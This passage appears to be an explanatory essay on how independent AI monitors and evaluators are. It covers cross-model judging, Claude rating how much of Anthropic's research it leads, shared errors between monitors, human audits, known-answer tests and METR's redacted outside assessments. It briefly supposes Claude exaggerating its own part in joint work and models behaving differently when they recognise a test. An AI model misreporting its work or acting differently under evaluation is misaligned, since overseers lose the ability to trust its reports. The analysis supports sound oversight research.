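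A model from a different family isn't always a better judge. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Panickssery and colleagues that language models favour their own text, which is a reason to use a second model. But it also cites work by Lin and colleagues in which weaker models were sometimes better than stronger ones at criticising their own answers.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compares two signs of error in a model's answers: the model's own uncertainty and a second model's reaction to the answers. The score is the probability that a measure ranks a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so 0.5 is chance. The table shows two of the model pairs, using the better of two measures of the second model's reaction. All four models come from different families.

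| Model that answered (accuracy) | Model that checked (accuracy) | Score of the first model's own uncertainty | Score of the second model's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (39%) | Mistral-7B (66%) | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Qwen-7B (59%) | Llama-3-8B (67%) | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The second model helped when it was much more accurate than the first, but not when it was only slightly more accurate. A differently trained monitor is useful only if it can also detect false reports. The weaker monitor in the worked example was the better check partly because it still caught 60% of them.

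### When Claude rated Claude's work

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a measurement of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. Mint reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this research, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a human supervises.

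Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, as described in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude researched how people and AI did these tasks, and a separate Claude model judged how automated they were.

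All three forms of dependence could affect the result. Claude may have written some of the records, the judge presumably relied on what the first Claude had found, and the judge was also a version of Claude. Suppose somebody discovered that Claude exaggerates its own part in joint work. The judge might have accepted the exaggeration for the same reason the first Claude made it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work.

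The low February figure is somewhat reassuring. If Anthropic rated both months the same way, a judge that often credited Claude with work led by humans would have produced a higher figure in February too. But August probably had many more borderline tasks, and judges make most of their mistakes on them. So the rise is probably real, but the 26% could be several points too high or too low.

People who did the work could rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. They would make mistakes too. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, criticised the sample size and wording of a survey about model use that an earlier Anthropic risk report partly relied on. It also pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. But the human raters' errors would differ from Claude's, so agreement between the two sets of ratings would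 be stronger evidence than agreement between two versions of Claude.

### Making the check more independent

Using a monitor from another developer removes some of the shared background, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that models from different companies still have a lot in common. Switching developers also doesn't remove shared evidence if the new monitor reads the same report, or prevent conferring if it reads the same explanation.

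The company could keep its old monitor and accept a report only if both monitors in the worked example pass it. If the two monitors' other errors are unrelated, about 10% of accepted reports would be false, compared with 21% for the first monitor alone and 15% for the second. But the company would reject about 10% of true reports, instead of 5% with one monitor.

A cheaper option is to have the same model do the task in a different form. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models turned programming tasks into formal specifications, which are exact logical statements of what a program should do. The researchers compared pairs of specifications written in the same formal language with pairs written in two different ones. Using two languages reduced shared errors, but many remained. Among pairs where both specifications were wrong, the share that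 were wrong in the same way fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on one set of tasks and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another.

Human auditors' backgrounds differ from the system's much more than an AI monitor's does. But to find problems the monitor missed, they need to read a random sample of the reports it passed. The roughly 50 transcripts a week that reach humans at Anthropic are those its monitoring system ranked highest in priority, so reading them can show whether the monitor raises false alarms, but not what it misses.

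Suppose auditors check 50 passed reports from the worked example. They should expect about four false ones if the monitor's errors are separate from the system's, and about eleven if half the false reports rest on a shared error. Finding ten false reports would be almost 30 times more likely in the second case. But auditors who see only the system's report have the same evidence as the monitor, and those who see the monitor's verdict first may defer to it. A small sample is also unlikely to catch rare problems. If one passed report in 10,000 hides something disastrous, the chance that a sample of 50 includes such a report is about 0.5%.

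Tests with known answers need fewer cases because testers can use only false reports. A monitor that passes 60% of false reports is about 46 times as likely to pass exactly six out of ten as one that passes 20%. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring error rates this way for each combination of model and judge.

A high pass rate doesn't prove that the monitor shares the system's errors, because some errors would fool any monitor. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a way to separate the two cases, using questions about medical images. Six models judged their own and each other's answers without knowing which model had written them, producing 122,364 judgements. The researchers then tested whether each model accepted its own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, allowing for the possibility that some models' mistakes are more convincing to every judge.

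Known-answer tests measure dependence but do not remove it. They also cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought to include, whereas a random audit can find errors nobody anticipated. Like tests of a smaller sibling model, they are less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

An outside evaluator is useful mainly because it doesn't share the company's interest in a good result. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report and found that the evidence in it didn't adequately support the report's conclusion, so METR is willing to criticise companies that cooperate with it.

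An evaluator with no stake in a company can still depend on the company for evidence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) describes a later assessment in which METR interviewed Anthropic's staff and spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data that the company provided. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the data had been misleading, METR might have repeated Anthropic's mistake. METR also warned that the faster progress might be limited to tasks that software or a language model can grade, so the estimate may still depend partly on AI judges.

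The public has even less evidence to judge by. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. This is a useful safeguard, but readers still have to trust METR about what the material showed. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

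Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, so that they could look for evidence themselves instead of relying on what the company selects. But people can't read a billion agent decisions a month, so the evaluators would need AI models to do most of the reading. If every organisation used Claude for this, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it appeared.
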